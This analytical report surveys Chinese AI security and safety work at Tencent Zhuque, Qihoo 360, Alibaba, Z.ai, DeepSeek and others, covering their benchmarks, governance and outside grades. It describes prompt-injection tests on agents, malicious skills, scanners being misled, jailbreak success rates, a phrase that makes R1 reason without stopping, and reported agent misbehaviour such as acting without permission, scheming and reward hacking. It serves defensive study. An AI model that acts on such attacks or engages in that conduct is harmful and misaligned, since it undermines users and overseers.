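Zhuque's figures on how common the risks are need more care. The lab reports that 27,818 skills, or 74.6%, requested network access, which implies a total of about 37,000 skills, not 50,000. It also reports that the 20 most productive developers published 5,422 skills, or 12.9%, which implies a total of about 42,000. Perhaps some skills lacked the relevant data, but the study includes no explanation. Most useful skills need internet access, so requesting it is weak evidence of danger.

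For a later benchmark, Zhuque and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, chose 5,520 test cases from 62,652 skills and ran the scanner on them with nine language models. With Claude Opus 4.6, the scanner caught 99.7% of the bad skills but flagged 6.6% of the harmless ones. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it caught 96.4% and wrongly flagged 1.2%.

On a marketplace with 50,000 skills, nearly all of them harmless, those rates would mean roughly 3,300 false alarms with the first model and 600 with the second. A marketplace with few human reviewers might reasonably prefer the second, even though it misses more harmful skills. The results probably overstate the scanner's performance somewhat, because Zhuque helped to build both the scanner and the benchmark.

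Zhuque also tests products from other Chinese developers. It ran 14,560 tests of whether hidden instructions could mislead DeepSeek Harness, DeepSeek's agent software, and reported high success rates for several kinds of attack. According to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *About Us*, DeepSeek has officially recommended AI-Infra-Guard, so the relationship doesn't seem hostile. Equally detailed results for Hunyuan would be better evidence of whether the lab can publish bad news about Tencent.

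### Zhou Hongyi and 360's research

At Qihoo 360, in contrast to Tencent, the most senior voice on AI security is famous and the researchers are hard to identify. Zhou Hongyi (周鸿祎) is the company's founder, chairman and chief executive. In June 2026 he presented two AI models for security work at the ISC.AI 2026 conference, according to ThreatCluster's *China's Qihoo 360 Launches AI Models to Compete with US Cybersecurity Tools* (2026). One looks for vulnerabilities and the other automates defence.

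It is unclear who runs 360's AI security research day to day. The company's web page about its Vulcan Team and big-data analysis laboratory describes what the products do but does not name a head of AI security. Zhou's title makes him responsible for the whole company, which is weak evidence that he directs the research himself.

The vulnerability model found 3,432 software flaws, of which the Chinese government had confirmed 105, or about 3%. The rest may also be real, because confirming a flaw takes time and officials may not have examined them all. Until they do, the total is little evidence of how good the model is. Zhou also admitted that 360's models were 20–30% behind American ones. Founders rarely admit this kind of thing at a product launch, and doing so makes him more credible. It also suits his sales pitch, because he argued that a professional team of attackers and defenders matters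 more than a single advanced model, and 360 can sell such a team's work.

### Using models to police models

Zhou's main proposal is *yi mo zhi mo* (以模治模), which GMT8 Press' *Zhou Hongyi* (2026) translates as "using models to control models". He presented it at a meeting of the Internet Society of China on 19 April 2026. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported in *周鸿祎谈AI风险* that he saw unpredictable behaviour and new kinds of attack as obstacles to companies' use of agents. He proposed using security agents to counter these risks.

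He does not want companies to use fewer agents. At the same meeting he predicted that China would have around ten billion agents within three to five years, and that staff would learn to manage teams of humans and agents. At a forum in Chongli in January, he had said that agents need experts' unwritten knowledge and should work under human direction and supervision (Huanqiu's *周鸿祎剧透360将发布“短剧智能体* (2026)). People probably could not closely supervise ten billion agents, so if his forecast is right, other AI systems would have to do much of the supervision.

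360 would profit from all of this because it sells both agents and protection against them. It gains if customers believe that they need agents and that using them without protection is dangerous. In the January speech Zhou also announced that 360 would soon release an agent that turns scripts into animated dramas. At the Zhongguancun Forum later in the year, he argued that general-purpose agents like OpenClaw were not stable or consistent enough for complex business work and that most companies couldn't build their own, which left a huge market for custom agents (Huanqiu, *周鸿祎中关村论坛演讲*).

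Even so, there is a good case that Zhou is right, and some of the best evidence comes from Tencent. An automated auditor caught the malicious skill that had passed ClawHub's checks. Nobody could read tens of thousands of skills by hand each time their developers changed them. Ant's guardrail models are based on the same reasoning.

Attacks by AI strengthen the argument, because a defender without AI is at a serious disadvantage against an attacker that isn't limited to human speed. In July 2026, Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had faced a fully autonomous cyberattack. The guardrails on American models hindered its defence, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model.

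The incident is also relevant to the debate over open models. Zhou took no position on that debate in the April remarks that Huanqiu reported. A defender can adapt an open model and keep using it when a commercial provider's safeguards would block the work. Attackers can do the same, so one successful defence doesn't settle whether open release makes people safer overall. The incident also doesn't help 360's sales much, because a company that can defend itself with a free model has less reason to buy a security agent.

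A model that polices other models can be fooled too, which is a weakness in Zhou's slogan. Yang and colleagues treat their own scanner as a target, since it reads material that an attacker may have written to mislead it. They limit which files it can open and never let it run the skill it is checking. They also use ordinary rules wherever these are good enough, because rules cost less to run and give the same answer every time. Wei Tao at Ant likewise wants ordinary code to handle fixed procedures. Their approach seems better than policing models with models alone, particularly for permissions, where a simple block can stop an action however persuasive the agent is.

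Zhou also sits on the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the government but can't pass laws. As a member, he called in 2025 and 2026 for "AI plus security", including using AI to simulate attacks on companies. It is unclear whether these proposals had any effect. The official guidance on agents from May 2026 calls for attack detection, but officials were already worried about OpenClaw and may have acted without Zhou's influence.

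Zhuque and Zhou both benefit when people take the risks of agents seriously, but outsiders can check Zhuque's work more easily. They can run AI-Infra-Guard and download the benchmark, but mostly have to trust 360's count of vulnerabilities. Zhuque also works inside a company that trains frontier models, so it could find a problem in Hunyuan before release and take it to the people able to fix it, provided Yao's department listens. Zhou is freer to criticise other developers' models in public, but he can't make those developers change anything, and 360 could gain sales if their customers get worried.

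## Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and the model start-ups

The heads of security and model safety at Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei in late 2026 are unconfirmed, as are the people they report to. All three companies promised in the AIIA commitments to designate a leader for AI safety, so each presumably has one. Among the start-ups, Z.ai has described its safety team to outsiders without naming the team's head. The evidence about what the companies do is better, especially for Alibaba and Z.ai.

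### Alibaba's two safety teams

Alibaba splits the safety work on its Qwen models between the Qwen team and the company's security team, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its index grades AI developers. The index's entries on risk governance do not name the head of either team or show whether the two teams share a boss who could settle a dispute.

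The fullest account of Alibaba's safety work is a chapter on safety and governance that the company published on 17 April 2025 with the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a standards body under the industry ministry. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* summarises the chapter but does not identify which team handles each step, so any description of how the teams divide the work is partly a guess.

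Safety work starts in training. Alibaba fine-tunes the model on example answers, then uses direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The examples reflect Chinese regulations and culture. Annotators follow detailed rulebooks, and Alibaba logs their work so that it can trace problems later. Training changes the model itself, so the Qwen team almost certainly controls this step.

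Alibaba's red teamers attack the model before release. They use Moyu, a platform that simulates real deployments, and RedChain, which automatically generates attacks in several media or languages, or over several rounds of conversation. Either the Qwen team or the security team could do this. The Qwen team would be testing its own work, while the security team might have less say over the release date.

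Once a model is in use, Alibaba answers some common questions from a library of pre-approved replies. If the library has no suitable reply, filters screen both the user's question and the model's answer. Alibaba says it improved on Meta's Prompt Guard, a filter for users' questions, by reducing false alarms. It also uses constitutional AI, a technique in which a model judges answers against written principles. Automated systems and human staff deal with harmful content that spreads on Qwen-based platforms. The security team probably does much of this work, because it resembles ordinary moderation.

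The split between training and filtering matters because Alibaba releases many Qwen models openly. People who download one get the results of the safety training but not the reply library or the filters on Alibaba's own services, so the Qwen team's work is their main protection. Alibaba argued in the chapter that open-source AI may need licences that limit use more strictly than ordinary software licences do. Yet it releases some Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that does not restrict what people use them for.

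Concordia AI found that Alibaba's practices mostly served to comply with Chinese rules, and that the chapter did not discuss catastrophic risks. Two weeks earlier, the international relations scholar Lu Chuanying had told an audience at Alibaba that existential risk from AI was a more critical danger than AI's threats to national and military security.

Alibaba's chapter describes techniques much like those of Western developers, but in 2025 the company was mainly using them to prevent different harms. This supports China Media Project's caution about the claim by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that "China cares about the same safety risks as us".

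Alibaba has disclosed more since then. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised its openness about Qwen's tendency to misbehave and thought it had properly addressed an incident in which an agent acted without permission. The institute counted four technical safety research papers relevant to extreme risks from Alibaba since 2024, none from Z.ai or DeepSeek, and 46 from Anthropic since 2023.

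Alibaba employees can take concerns to a Compliance Officer, and the company's Code of Ethics forbids retaliation. But the officer handles breaches of law and company policy in general, so the post is a poor substitute for a head of AI safety. The reviewers also cited retaliation against a sexual assault whistleblower at Alibaba, a case that might make engineers hesitate to report a dangerous model.

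### Baidu and Huawei

Baidu and Huawei are not in the institute's index. The institute chose companies mainly by their models' April 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard.

It is unclear how much of the safety work on ERNIE, Baidu's family of models, belongs to the company's wider security department. If Baidu follows the pattern CAICT found at large companies, with AI *anquan* under one business department, its security staff could test ERNIE and screen its output but would still need the model team to change ERNIE's training.

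Huawei's global cybersecurity and privacy officer serves customers and governments that want to know whether its equipment is secure and how the company handles personal data. Researchers on Pangu, Huawei's family of AI models, deal with separate questions, such as whether a model will help with a dangerous request. The officer may also be Huawei's designated leader under the AIIA commitments, but this is unconfirmed.

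### Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot

Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026. It described a Safety Center with at least ten technical staff who work on immediate product safety. They try to prevent jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), build classifiers that detect unsafe content, and run controls on the live service. Z.ai did not list any longer-term safety research, although the question covered it.

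OpenAI answered the same question by naming Johannes Heidecke as head of Safety Systems and Mia Glaese as head of Alignment. The institute had asked for each team's name, purpose and size, but not its leader. Z.ai's omission of names was therefore not a refusal, and is only weak evidence of secrecy.

Z.ai also reported having an emergency plan with a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster. It said it could roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had held a live drill in the past year. So at least one person at Z.ai should have clear authority in a crisis, but that person may have no say in whether to release a model.

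Z.ai also said it must notify a regulator if a model exceeds the company's threshold for unacceptable risk in tests. Outsiders cannot tell where that threshold is, because the company had still not published a safety framework two years after signing the Seoul commitments. Z.ai said it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI safe and controllable, but had not published it because the field was changing quickly and many uncertainties remained.

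Z.ai's controls on internal use are more concrete. Before employees use a new model widely, the company checks it for risks such as scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. These checks are less strict than those for a public release. The company also keeps logs of internal use for at least 30 days and analyses them for abnormal activity.

In September 2026, Concordia AI reported on Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3. A staged release lets a developer watch how some users behave before giving everyone access. The GLM-5.3 release suggests that someone at Z.ai can hold back full access, though that person may not work at the Safety Center.

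DeepSeek did not answer the survey, and the institute found no safety team there and no public plan for monitoring models inside the company. Some people at DeepSeek do seem to work on alignment. In October 2026, Concordia AI covered the company's methods for reducing reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the task properly. The engineers who train the agents are the obvious people to fix this, and they can do so without a head of safety. Severe misuse is harder to leave to them, because somebody has to decide which dangerous abilities to test for and what result would stop a release.

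Moonshot did not sign the AIIA commitments, and the institute does not grade it. But Moonshot has curbed cyber offence in its Kimi models, as Concordia AI reported in late October 2026. Who at the company made that decision is unconfirmed.

### How the index graded Chinese companies

The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the areas that matched their expertise. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

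| Area | Alibaba Cloud | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D- | F | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ |

Anthropic had the highest overall grade of the nine. On a scale that runs up to 4.3, Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba 0.87, a meaningless difference. DeepSeek scored 0.47, ahead of only the French company Mistral. Z.ai and DeepSeek both received a D the previous winter, while Alibaba's grade did not change.

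On governance, the institute found that none of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, so outsiders cannot see who approves a release, who may challenge the decision or who audits the process. Reviewers raised Alibaba's and Z.ai's grades slightly for having dedicated safety teams. They recommended that all three companies publish their governance structures and adopt whistleblower policies.

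The companies also got a little credit for signing the AIIA's July 2025 framework, though the institute probably meant the December 2024 commitments. The mistake hardly affects the grades, and one reviewer dismissed such commitments as generic.

The F grades for risk assessment reflect how little the companies publish about dangerous capabilities. The institute found no biological or chemical risk evaluations for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or DeepSeek's V4, and no details of any for Z.ai's GLM-5. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on the CyberGym benchmark, but it presented the score as a measure of ability, and the institute did not treat it as a risk assessment.

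### Does the index reward publication over practice?

A company could test its models thoroughly in private and still get an F. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice and may undervalue things like safety culture.

The grades give this objection some support, because Alibaba and Z.ai trail OpenAI by much more where published documents count for more. In the "current harms" area, which relies heavily on benchmarks that outsiders can run, they were only one step below OpenAI and well above Meta. In risk assessment, which depends much more on what companies publish, OpenAI got a C+ and both Chinese companies failed.

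Chinese companies might also disclose to the regulator what Western companies disclose publicly. To account for this, the institute gave its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each area. But this defence is weak for severe risks, because the institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers frontier risks or sets out how to assess them. A company can therefore satisfy the regulator without testing for them. In an interview that ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* highlights, the law professor Zhang Linghan also explained that China's frontier AI rules do not require regular red teaming.

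Alibaba and DeepSeek could also have answered the survey. The institute publishes the answers, so they could not have used it to report tests they wanted to keep confidential, but Z.ai described its team and emergency plan without revealing much. An F in risk assessment is best read as showing that the company has given the public almost no reason to trust its testing. It is weaker evidence that the company does no testing.

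### What tests of the models found

Outside tests avoid much of this problem because they do not rely on a company's own account. In July 2025, CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Z.ai's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable".

According to ChinAI, CAICT anonymised most of its results. Eleven models were medium or high risk, and Z.ai and DeepSeek supplied only six models, so at least five of Alibaba's nine Qwen models must have been medium or high risk. This does not show that Alibaba did worse than the other two companies, since all six of their models could also have been in those categories.

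Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that people without expertise got working attack code from the models in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time against advanced prompt attacks, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

Tests of DeepSeek's R1 found other weaknesses. CAICT and Ant Group found sensitive content in 6% of the model's reasoning. A filter that checked only the final answer would miss it. Researchers at Peking University found that a short phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree could make R1 reason without stopping. An attacker could use it to waste a provider's computing power.

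CAICT invited companies to register for another round of tests in June and July 2026 and offered certificates to participants. The tests are useful, but a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers 15 leading developers worldwide, including DeepSeek. It tracks cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reported that, in the platform's early results, risk had risen sharply in all four areas over the previous year. Concordia AI launched a second version on 19 July 2026 and announced in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

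That headline result covers the whole field, so it does not show how Alibaba, Z.ai or DeepSeek compare. A company's index can also rise without its safety team becoming careless, because a more capable model is more dangerous if its safeguards stay the same. But the platform fills a gap in official testing. CAICT did not discuss biological or chemical risks in its November 2025 safety report, and it gave loss of control a medium-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.
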